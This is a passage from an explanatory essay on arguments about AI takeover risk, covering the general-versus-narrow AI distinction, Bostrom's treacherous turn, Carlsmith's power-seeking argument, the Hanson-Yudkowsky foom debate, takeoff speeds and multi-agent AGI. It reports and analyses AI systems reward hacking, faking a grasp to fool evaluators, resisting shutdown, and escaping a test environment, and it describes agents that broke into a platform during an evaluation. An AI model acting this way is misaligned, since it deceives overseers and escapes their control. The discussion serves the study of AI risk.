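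### Whether a narrow system's failures stay local

Omohundro's chess robot looks like a counterexample to the claim that narrow systems fail only locally. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on the website of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that the example is impossible by definition. A chess program searches a space of chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would let it search the same space more deeply, but never find a strategy that involves a power cable.

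This is true of Deep Blue, since no arrangement of pieces on the board represents an off switch. But Omohundro assumed a system with at least some ability to predict the effects of its actions in the world, and a robot that fights off the person unplugging it must be able to represent plugs and people. An article in Scientific American makes the same assumption about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off.

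These robots have a narrow goal but broad knowledge, while Deep Blue was narrow in both respects. People who call a system safe because it is narrow must be relying on its narrow knowledge and abilities. A narrow goal gives no protection if Omohundro is right that self-protection and resources help with almost any goal.

Even a system that cannot plan outside its domain may cause damage within it. Bostrom describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in detail. At 2:32 that afternoon, a US mutual fund company started a program to sell a large number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program adjusted its speed to the volume of trading. The buyers were mostly other programs designed to resell the contracts within moments, and they pushed up the volume by passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. The selling program treated the high volume as a sign that the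 market could absorb more, so it sold faster.

Some of the trading programs then withdrew, and prices kept falling. At the lowest point, the market had lost about a trillion dollars in value, and some shares traded for one cent or for $100,000. An automatic safeguard halted trading in the contracts at 2:45. Trading resumed five seconds later, and prices soon recovered most of their losses.

These programs could only trade, and nobody had designed them to cause a crash. The effects reached people who had never heard of the contracts, because the programs were connected to a market that millions of people depend on. So the failures of a narrow system can be large and hard to predict. How far the damage spreads depends on what the system is connected to and how other systems react to it.

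Bostrom nevertheless treats the crash as a digression. The programs were not very intelligent, and he regards the threat they posed as fundamentally different from that of a superintelligence. The exchange stopped the trading without anyone having to outwit the programs, and officials later cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the crash.

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread or to avoid the cleaners. A power-seeking AI would try to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. An AI system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only within the limits of the power it already has, and it won't resist when people take that power away. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain the harm from such a system before it threatened everyone.

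This is a convincing reply to the flash crash, but the damage was limited partly because the exchange had installed an automatic stop, knowing that people would react too slowly. A narrow program whose actions nobody could halt or reverse, such as one that launched weapons, might do far more damage.

The misuse of narrow systems is harder to dismiss. In 2022, researchers in drug discovery showed that a specialised program for proposing new molecules could also propose highly toxic ones. Such a program cannot make or release a poison, but a person could supply the planning and knowledge of the world that it lacks, and with its help may be able to kill a great many people. Developers who want to prevent mass casualties cannot ignore this danger, even though the program would not be acting on goals of its own, which is why some of them set separate thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology.

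A narrower version of the argument still holds. A system that knows nothing about the wider world cannot plan and carry out a campaign against humanity by itself. This is a good reason to connect AI takeover with broad knowledge, but it does not show that only general systems can pose a catastrophic risk.

### Abilities that might arrive separately

The argument also depends on what a general system could do with its abilities. Bostrom listed six kinds of task that would matter most in a struggle for control, and called sufficient excellence at any one of them a superpower:

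- improving AI, including itself
- planning how to achieve distant goals against intelligent opposition
- manipulating people
- hacking
- inventing new technology, such as weapons
- earning money through intellectual work.

A full superintelligence would have all six skills, but Bostrom also considered systems that begin with only one. A machine that was excellent at AI research could use this skill to give itself the other five. A machine that was excellent at strategy might manoeuvre human programmers into improving it. He also imagined a specialised engineering system that designs molecular machines, including weapons, from a user's rough description. He doubted that such a system could succeed without wider abilities, because it might have to interpret what the user wanted, obtain materials and deal with unexpected faults.

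He concluded that building a machine with any of the six superpowers appears to be "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. If he was right, nobody could build a machine with one of these abilities much before building a general one, so AI would probably become dangerous at around the time it became general. Otherwise, a system might become dangerous in one respect while still poor at many ordinary tasks.

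The history of chess is a reason to doubt this argument, since fast search turned out to be enough to play at the highest level. Bostrom recounts this himself, and is tempted to speculate that some key ability involved in programming might also have a surprisingly simple solution. But chess has fixed rules and a small board. Hacking a company or manipulating a government involves many kinds of knowledge, so it was reasonable in 2014 to think these abilities would be harder to separate from other abilities.

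An earlier summary of the argument had already relied on a single ability, AI research. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suggested in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the first AI with "humanlike AI research abilities" might become superintelligent before researchers and governments could develop adequate safety measures. This version doesn't require the machine to have unrelated abilities, such as cooking or writing a good novel, before the process begins. They acknowledged that progress could also slow down as the machine used up the easiest improvements.

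In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. No system could yet do every cognitive task people can do, so the break-in is evidence against the idea that AI systems will cause serious trouble on their own only after they become fully general. It is weaker evidence about narrow systems, because the agents had much broader abilities than a chess or trading program. The agents also came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. The incident is easiest to explain if one of the six abilities can reach a harmful level in a fairly broad system while others lag behind.

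### Unintended goals

The orthogonality thesis shows at most that an intelligent machine could have a goal nobody would want it to have. Bostrom argued that this is likely because simple, pointless goals are easier to program than good ones. For a programmer, counting how many digits of pi a machine has calculated is much easier than measuring human flourishing. A team in a hurry to get its machine working might therefore choose a simple goal.

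Most developers today train a system by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, rather than writing its goal into it by hand. Carlsmith describes how this can go wrong in a different way. Developers who wanted a system to complete a boat race rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained with human feedback to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping the object.

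Correct rewards might not solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines training a system to reach the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks the exit in every training example. The system might learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit. Its developers would discover this only when they tried it in a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

All these systems are narrow, so unintended goals can appear at any level of generality, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on the distinction between narrow and general AI. The drives that Omohundro described depend more on what the system can do. A system that steers a boat in circles cannot represent the possibility that someone might retrain it, so it has no reason to hide what it is doing. The drives also depend on the system's goal. Carlsmith notes that a system with only short-term aims has less to gain from collecting resources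 or deceiving people, although he expects demand for systems that pursue long-term aims, such as running a company.

Bostrom's best reason for expecting an abrupt change is what he called the treacherous turn. A machine with unwanted goals may work out that its developers will modify or confine it if it misbehaves, which gives it a reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to win. Meanwhile, people might have learned from driverless cars and other machines that smarter systems have fewer accidents. They might take the new machine's good behaviour as further evidence of this, although the pattern would fail without warning beyond a certain point.

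If this is right, then a gradual increase in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. The turning point depends on whether the machine understands its situation and whether it could overcome the people trying to stop it, not on how many kinds of task it can do. A machine could meet both conditions and still be incompetent at many human jobs, so the turning point need not come at the human level. The second condition also varies with the defences, so the same machine might find it worthwhile to cooperate in a well-protected laboratory and to rebel in a careless one.

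### Three properties in place of "AGI"

Carlsmith reconstructed the argument without making AGI one of its terms. He complained that people use "AGI" in several senses, sometimes for little more than "the big AI thing". He also thought that people who contrast it with narrow AI tend to confuse what a system could learn to do with what it can already do. He asked instead about systems with three properties:

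- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to predict, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

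Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. The first two are that it will become possible and affordable to build systems with these properties, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. The last two are that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, and he described such estimates as subjective and unstable.

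The three properties sort familiar systems better than the words "narrow" and "general" do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith says much the same about self-driving cars. A language model that writes an excellent business plan is not planning in his sense unless it chooses its words to achieve some objective. Omohundro's chess robot would have all three properties if it could hack other computers as well as he feared, even though its goals concern only chess.

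None of the properties requires a system to match people at everything. A system that was superhuman at military strategy and hacking might qualify even if it couldn't translate a poem. Carlsmith also allows for the capability to come from many smaller systems working together.

Carlsmith's criteria do not draw a sharp line either. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and the tasks that give someone power change as society and technology change. He admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise, and he deliberately set it low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. He had never heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

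Carlsmith's approach lets people examine the properties separately and try to leave some of them out. A system could be superb at one kind of medical research but have no skill at hacking, persuasion or military strategy. He thinks it would be much less dangerous than a system with all these skills, and about as useful for curing cancer. But he also sees reasons why developers might prefer general systems. A factory owner would rather not buy new robots whenever the product changes, and one assistant who handles email, travel and scheduling is easier to work with than three who each handle one task.

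The requirement for strategic awareness keeps some of the old distinction. To predict what would happen if people tried to switch it off, a system has to know something about computers, organisations and human behaviour. This knowledge is broad, and Deep Blue had none of it. But broad knowledge is a less demanding requirement than broad skill. A system could know enough about people to see why they might shut it down long before it could do most of their jobs.

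### Restatements since 2025

Some writers still attach the danger to machines that far exceed people, as Good and Bostrom did, rather than to the first machine that can do everything a person can. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, subtitled "why superhuman AI would kill us all". The title is much less hedged than Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, in which he urged readers to avoid sweeping predictions about what AIs will do.

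In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the problem up further than Carlsmith did. For catastrophes that an AI system causes by acting on its own, they consider its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, ability to persist and strategic competence, and the weakness of the safeguards. They treat human misuse separately because a person could cause severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. They reject the rule that more capable AI is always more dangerous.

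They express the general problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and stop those systems. The gap between the two can widen because AI improves faster than control does. It can also widen while AI stays the same, for example if a company dismisses the people who monitor its systems.

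Nobody can currently calculate this gap, since neither quantity has an agreed scale. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this and use the formula only to organise their questions. They also point out that a widening gap is not always dangerous, because the safeguards may have started out much stronger than necessary. Still, the formula shows why no fixed level of generality could mark the start of danger. Fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them on a large enough scale or let them make important decisions, and a much more general system might be safe behind good enough defences.

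They are equally strict with people who predict extinction. Anyone who predicts it has to explain how the harm would spread, why nobody would manage to stop it, and why no group of survivors anywhere could adapt and recover. A break-in at a technology company or a stock market crash is evidence about how the harm might start, but each later step needs its own evidence.

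## Whether generality needs a single mechanism or a single agent

Many people who warned about general AI imagined one machine that somebody would invent and switch on. One assumption in this picture is that general ability comes from a compact mechanism, so the team that discovers it could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. The other is that the machine would be a single agent pursuing a goal. Neither assumption follows from defining AGI only by the range of tasks a system can do, and critics had disputed both by 2012.

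### A few deep insights or many small ones

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the compact mechanism in posts on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again before an audience in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it soon overtakes everything else.

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a small team combines some deep new insights with other researchers' published work and builds an AI good enough to rewrite its own program. The rewriting sets off the intelligence explosion that Good had described. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers still needed about ten insights as important as Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect. He was sure they needed more than one and thought they probably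 needed fewer than a hundred.

Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he thought at least 90% of this was junk, so the plan of the brain has to be fairly short. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human brains, because the two species separated only about five million years ago. Yet chimpanzees contribute almost nothing to the economy. He concluded that a small change in a mind's architecture, the basic structure that lets it learn, can make an enormous difference.

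Hanson thought that content mattered more, meaning the facts, routines and strategies a mind has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-designed city in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, but few people would move there, because New York is valuable mainly for its people and the many specific things they do. He also attributed human success to accumulated culture. He thought that if a group of people with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

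This disagreement led to different predictions about whether one project could pull ahead. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights were. Suppose one team finds an insight so powerful that its AI can look for the next one more efficiently than all the other teams combined. The AI then uses each new insight to restructure itself and search faster, and after enough rounds it might learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows. But if the insights are small and numerous, each gives its discoverer only a slight lead. Other teams copy it or find something equally useful, and they all speed up together. Hanson pointed out that every team would benefit from computers being much faster than neurons.

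Hanson expected progress to come from small insights because most of the value in past innovation had come from them. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, and then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a small group with the right ideas could ever outgrow the rest of the economy, this one should have had a chance, but it lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson thought the team lacked the thousands of minor improvements that come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the team's tools didn't help it enough in building better ones, whereas an AI's improvements to its own intelligence would strongly help it make further improvements.

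Hanson also estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from insignificance to taking over the world, and he described Yudkowsky as expecting this in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might take some years to reach a critical point, and the AI would then need to improve by a factor of a hundred to a million to develop advanced nanotechnology. He thought his argument would still work if the rapid phase lasted two years. Hanson answered that people who noticed the AI after one year would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret that long.

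Despite their disagreement, Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over most mental work eventually, and Hanson thought this might make the whole economy grow much faster. He considered Yudkowsky's scenario improbable but was glad that somebody was working on it.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017, DeepMind presented a new Go program, AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions were trained on games between human experts, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and trained only by playing against itself. After three days, it was better than any person.

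Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). People had spent centuries developing Go strategy, and DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all of it. A single laboratory had done this without buying specialised components from other companies. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, even though no program was rewriting itself. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

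Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had never denied that a small team could make a big advance in one product. But he compared general AI with a nation's economy, which depends on so many products that no single invention changes its total output much. To change his mind, he wanted a dataset of software projects showing that the broadest systems had improved in unusually large jumps.

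AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a learning system can do without accumulated human knowledge in some domains. Go is especially favourable because the rules are fully specified, a program can play unlimited practice games, and the winner is always clear. A system learning to run a hospital has none of these advantages. Even DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, in which players cannot see the whole map, began by imitating human players. AlphaGo Zero therefore supported Yudkowsky's view of how quickly a machine could acquire depth, but did little to resolve the argument about breadth.

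### Gradual and sudden takeoff

By then the argument was discussed under the broader term "takeoff", which means the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a new case for gradual change. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself transform the world. He suggested testing this view by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

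World output currently grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. He claims that people would see the 19% phase before the 100% phase, and would have some time to test the systems and persuade governments to act. In a sudden takeoff, any method for making the AI safe would have to be ready beforehand.

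Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in late 2021, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Yudkowsky argued that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging the wings of one that almost worked. He also doubted that economic output would show how capable AI had become, because governments can keep a working driverless car off the roads for years, and an AI with hostile plans could pretend to be less capable than it was.

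He also returned to chimpanzees. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by roughly four, but only the second produced mathematics and nuclear weapons.

Christiano replied that evolution favoured whatever helped chimpanzees to survive and reproduce, not whatever would produce scientists, so a simple change that would have made them much better at technology could remain unused for millions of years. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will probably find it early, before much unused potential has built up. This is a strong answer to the evolutionary argument, although it assumes that developers know where to look.

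They also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky asked why progress should continue at its old pace once machines can think a million times faster than people. At that speed, the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing would pass in less than a day. Christiano answered that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, so the acceleration will begin gradually. He gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

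Gradual progress could still leave people little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The model has no sudden jumps, but if a government started work on a law at the 20% point and took five years to pass it, those systems would already exist.

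Christiano's test remains undecided in December 2026 because world output has not doubled within four years, let alone one. As he expected, developers have released a long series of increasingly capable models, many of them useful. Yudkowsky was right to distrust output as a measure, because AI can already do a great deal of skilled work while world economic growth still looks fairly ordinary.

### Scoring the debate against language models

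Language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text, gave people a new reason to revisit the arguments of 2008 and 2011. In a comment on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2019 and 2020. Both models used a simple standard design, the transformer, with a lot of computing power. GPT-3 could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training, and beat more specialised programs at some of them.

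This was a success for the idea of a simple architecture. Nobody had to build separate modules for translation, summarising and writing code. Yudkowsky has since claimed, correctly, that the result is closer to his view than to Hanson's, but he had not clearly predicted it. In 2008 he expected a few insights to be enough for human-level AI, which is different from expecting a simple network to become broadly capable as developers make it larger.

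He was badly wrong about computing power. In 2008 he estimated that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind as intelligent as a human's if someone wrote the right program. Leading developers needed warehouses full of specialised chips. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. This describes the following decade well, although improved methods mattered too.

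Hanson was also right that content would matter. A language model's simple network is of little use until it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which contains much of the culture he was talking about. But he had expected people to supply the content differently, and he admired Cyc, a project in which staff entered facts about the world by hand, much like the store of common-sense knowledge McCarthy had wanted. Yudkowsky dismissed this as teaching a computer to repeat sentences it did not understand. Language models overtook Cyc without needing its facts. Hanson also thought that computer copies of scanned human brains might well arrive before ordinary AI, but the copies still seem far away.

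Hanson also predicted that AI designs would converge, as designs usually do once a technology works, and this prediction did better. Yudkowsky had looked at the AI projects of 2008, which were all built differently, and expected it to be hard for one to use another's improvements. Most language models now use some version of the transformer, so an improvement to the transformer can help models that handle text, images or speech. Researchers can also attach a network that processes images to one that processes language. But they still usually train a new language model on its own data instead of transferring what an older one has learned, so AI projects share methods more than learned content.

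People who judge the debate disagree about the overall result, partly because they disagree about what counts as an insight. One person can describe GPT-4, a model from 2023, as GPT-3 with a hundred small improvements, and another as the same idea on a larger scale. Hanson was more accurate about how the industry developed, since several companies have models of similar ability and none is close to outcompeting the rest of the world. But he also wrote in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

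None of this rules out the sudden rise in ability that Yudkowsky feared most. He expected it to come after an AI could strongly improve itself, and allowed for years of ordinary progress before that. AI systems now help write code and produce training data for their successors, but people still direct much of the work. The steady progress so far is better evidence about how general ability develops than about what will happen when AI can do all of AI research.

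### Tools that only give answers

Even if general ability comes from a simple mechanism, a system with that ability need not pursue goals of its own. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this objection to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which starts with Google Maps. The software considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best. It has no reason to trick the driver into taking that route.

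Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as a choice between two programs. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with the reasons for choosing it and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can always choose to display the result. He thought this would be possible for AGI too, and that such an AGI could be extraordinarily useful, much safer, and even able to help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

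Karnofsky's tool differs from a dangerous agent locked in a box to answer questions, because the tool would have no goals and therefore no motive to escape.

Yudkowsky had already argued that a powerful system needs goals just to decide what to think about and which information to gather. Other readers of Karnofsky's proposal were more worried about the person reading the answer. A tool might display a plan for world peace, with a button to carry it out and a summary that doesn't mention that the plan kills everyone. The tool might leave this out without any intent to deceive, because it has no way to determine which consequences the user would want to hear about. People are likely to check less carefully as the plans get more complicated and the tool's record improves.

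The best-known reply is economic. Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers will prefer a system that does a job to one that tells them how, because they want the job done. A person who checks every step also becomes a bottleneck as the machine improves. Suppose a program takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a person takes one hour to approve it. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. If a better program needs just one hour, approval takes half the total time, and a competitor who skips it can work twice as fast.

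Chess went through something like this. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch mistakes. Later they mainly chose between moves the computer suggested. Gwern reports that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side had made an error, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

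Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, look something up or spend longer on a difficult question. It can also just answer, if that works best. So an agent should be able to do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when acting is worthwhile.

Language models fit this argument only partly. They got most of their breadth from predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing experiments or pursuing anything in the world, which is much closer to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. A supporter of tools could say that most of a model's ability comes from prediction and that training it to act adds comparatively little. But Gwern later noted that GPT-3 could imitate agents well, although it had learned only to predict text. Much of the text people write is about someone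 trying to achieve something, so a system that predicts it well has to model how such a person would behave. A user can then ask it to behave that way.

The economic argument has held up better. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, wrote that many people in Silicon Valley considered 2025 "the year of the agent", where an agent is AI that uses tools to plan and perform tasks over an extended period without supervision. One of his examples is an instruction to set up an online shop with $100,000 and earn a million. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that laboratories make their systems more agentic because users want it. It also describes OpenAI's o1 getting out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

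A product can still be a tool for one customer and an agent for another. The same language model can suggest a change to a program or make the change itself, depending on its permissions and the software around it. Karnofsky was right that developers can often separate tools from agents. But he was too optimistic in expecting tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because he gave too little weight to what people would pay for.

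Some analysts still tie generality to agency. A report from the policy research organisation RAND compares the economics of a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can do tasks on its own at least as well as humans and copy itself. It presents the Agent World as the one where AGI might emerge. This is reasonable for a study of two extremes, but it leaves out the possibility of a very capable general system that only gives advice.

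### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative in a January 2019 report, which he called comprehensive AI services. He argued that people should think about the services AI provides instead of imagining one superintelligent mind. One system might translate, another design circuits and another check the designs for faults. With enough services, and ways to combine them, customers could get any mental work done without anyone building a single agent that could do it all.

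The collection resembles the Kludge AI, except that one of its services is developing new services. When a customer brings a task that no existing system can do, the collection can produce a system that does it. The collection can therefore take on unfamiliar work even if each system in it stays within a fixed task.

Drexler thought AI could speed up its own development in the same way. Some systems would generate training data, others would propose designs or run tests, and engineers would use the results to build better systems. Development could become very fast without any program rewriting itself. He also stressed that a system can learn a skill and later use it without continuing to learn. A developer could give a system a task with limits on time, resources and side effects, and stop it when the task was finished. The drives that Omohundro described would do little to help such a system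 complete its task.

This was partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. The forecast may be wrong because, as Gwern pointed out, a customer may prefer one agent to coordinating a dozen services. Yudkowsky had raised a deeper difficulty in 2008, before Drexler published his proposal. He compared a machine with human-like ability in only one demanding field, such as biological research, to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Biological research requires forming new hypotheses, planning far ahead and using very abstract ideas, and he thought a machine that could do all this could learn many other jobs. If so, the most valuable services would need to contain general systems.

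Language models partly supported this objection. When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that an agent with so many functions would be unmanageably complicated. He conceded that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. A model without goals of its own could readily play the part of an AI planning to conquer the world if instructed to.

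He still thought his broad picture fitted the industry. Developers use extra training or instructions to adapt general models to particular jobs, and they often combine several models in one product. In his view, generality makes specialisation easier. He saw no good reason to prefer a single powerful agent to an equally capable group of systems with limited roles. He also expected people who misuse AI to be a greater threat than the AI itself.

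The arrangement is common in 2026, but its parts differ from the ones he first had in mind. A developer can run many copies of one model and instruct one to plan, others to write code and another to look for mistakes. Each has a narrow role but could do the others' work. The copy that checks for mistakes knows as much about people and computer networks as the one in charge. It keeps to its task because it was instructed to, whereas Deep Blue kept to chess because it could do nothing else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though their assignment was also limited.

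### General ability spread across many agents

Google DeepMind researchers have since revived the idea that general ability may first appear in a group of agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI". Each agent falls short of AGI, but their skills and tools complement each other, so together they can do the range of work that a general system could.

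A group of AI agents could, for example, produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the request. It asks a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue and income figures, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Standard communication protocols make such groups easier to assemble, because an agent can find and use a tool or another agent that its own developers did not supply.

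Their economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. A company will often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which creates a market for specialized models and for software that sends each job to the right one. Demand for a single convenient agent favors the opposite arrangement, but a customer could have both by using one agent that delegates to others without the customer noticing.

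It is less clear how much a group gains when its members are copies. Copies can exchange information quickly and may have fewer conflicting aims than a human team. But they may also share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies checking a proof could all make the same mistake. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which treats groups of AGI agents as a possible route to superintelligence, calls it an open question how far a group built on one language model becomes more intelligent than its members. Running copies in parallel gets more work done, but it is harder to establish whether they can solve kinds of problems that one copy could not solve with more time.

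Splitting general ability between agents does not necessarily remove the danger of unwanted goals. Drexler argued that competing services would not behave like one agent with one aim. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a group of agents can also act like a corporation, with aims and beliefs that differ from those of its members. Both can be right, since competitors in a market and employees in a firm have different reasons to cooperate. The safety that Drexler hoped for therefore depends partly on how the agents are organised.

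They also have to look at how the agents affect one another. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes agents that harmed other agents or destroyed shared resources to get materials more quickly, instead of following the group's strategy. It concludes that a group of individually safe agents is not safe by default. The flash crash of 2010 had already shown something similar with much simpler programs. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing and protecting each agent, separating markets of agents from critical systems, monitoring the whole group, and making someone legally responsible for what the group does. Assigning legal responsibility is difficult when hundreds of agents from different companies have each contributed a small part.

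A patchwork AGI would also be hard to recognise. An evaluator who tested each model separately could correctly report that none of them was general, and miss what they could do together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Such a group might improve slowly as new specialists join it, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for dividing up the work, without any change to the individual models. If people still did a few of the jobs, such as physical work or an occasional expert judgment, observers could disagree about whether the system counted as AGI.

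## Forecasting a single date for general AI

Observers cannot agree on when AGI arrived if they disagree about which systems count as AGI, and anyone forecasting its arrival has the same problem. For years few forecasters worried much about this, because the distinction between narrow and general AI seemed to make clear what they were forecasting. People who expected the danger to begin with AGI treated the question of when AI would become dangerous as the question of when AGI would arrive, which experts could answer with a year.

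### Asking experts for a year

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. The median answer for 50% was 2040. The results appear in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), first published in 2016.

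The remaining questions followed the steps of the risk argument, covering how long machines would take to get from HLMI to superintelligence and whether the outcome would be good or bad. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, and gave about a one-in-three chance that this development would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. None of the questions covered a catastrophe before HLMI.

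The date also depended on who answered the survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Most AI researchers at the time were building systems for specialised tasks, but those working on general intelligence were the most eager to reply. They were also more optimistic, with a median date of 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors.

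### Two dates for nearly the same thing

Katja Grace and colleagues looked for a more representative sample for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI but defined it much more strictly, requiring machines to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers.

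AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, says the researchers asked about human-level AI in three ways because they suspected that the wording of the question would affect the answers. Some people gave dates for HLMI. Others answered questions about particular jobs and then gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The third method, borrowed from Robin Hanson, was to ask how far the respondent's own subfield had come towards human-level AI and how long that had taken. If twenty years of work had covered a tenth of the distance, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace.

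The group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with 2,778 participants in the last of these. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by these years:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

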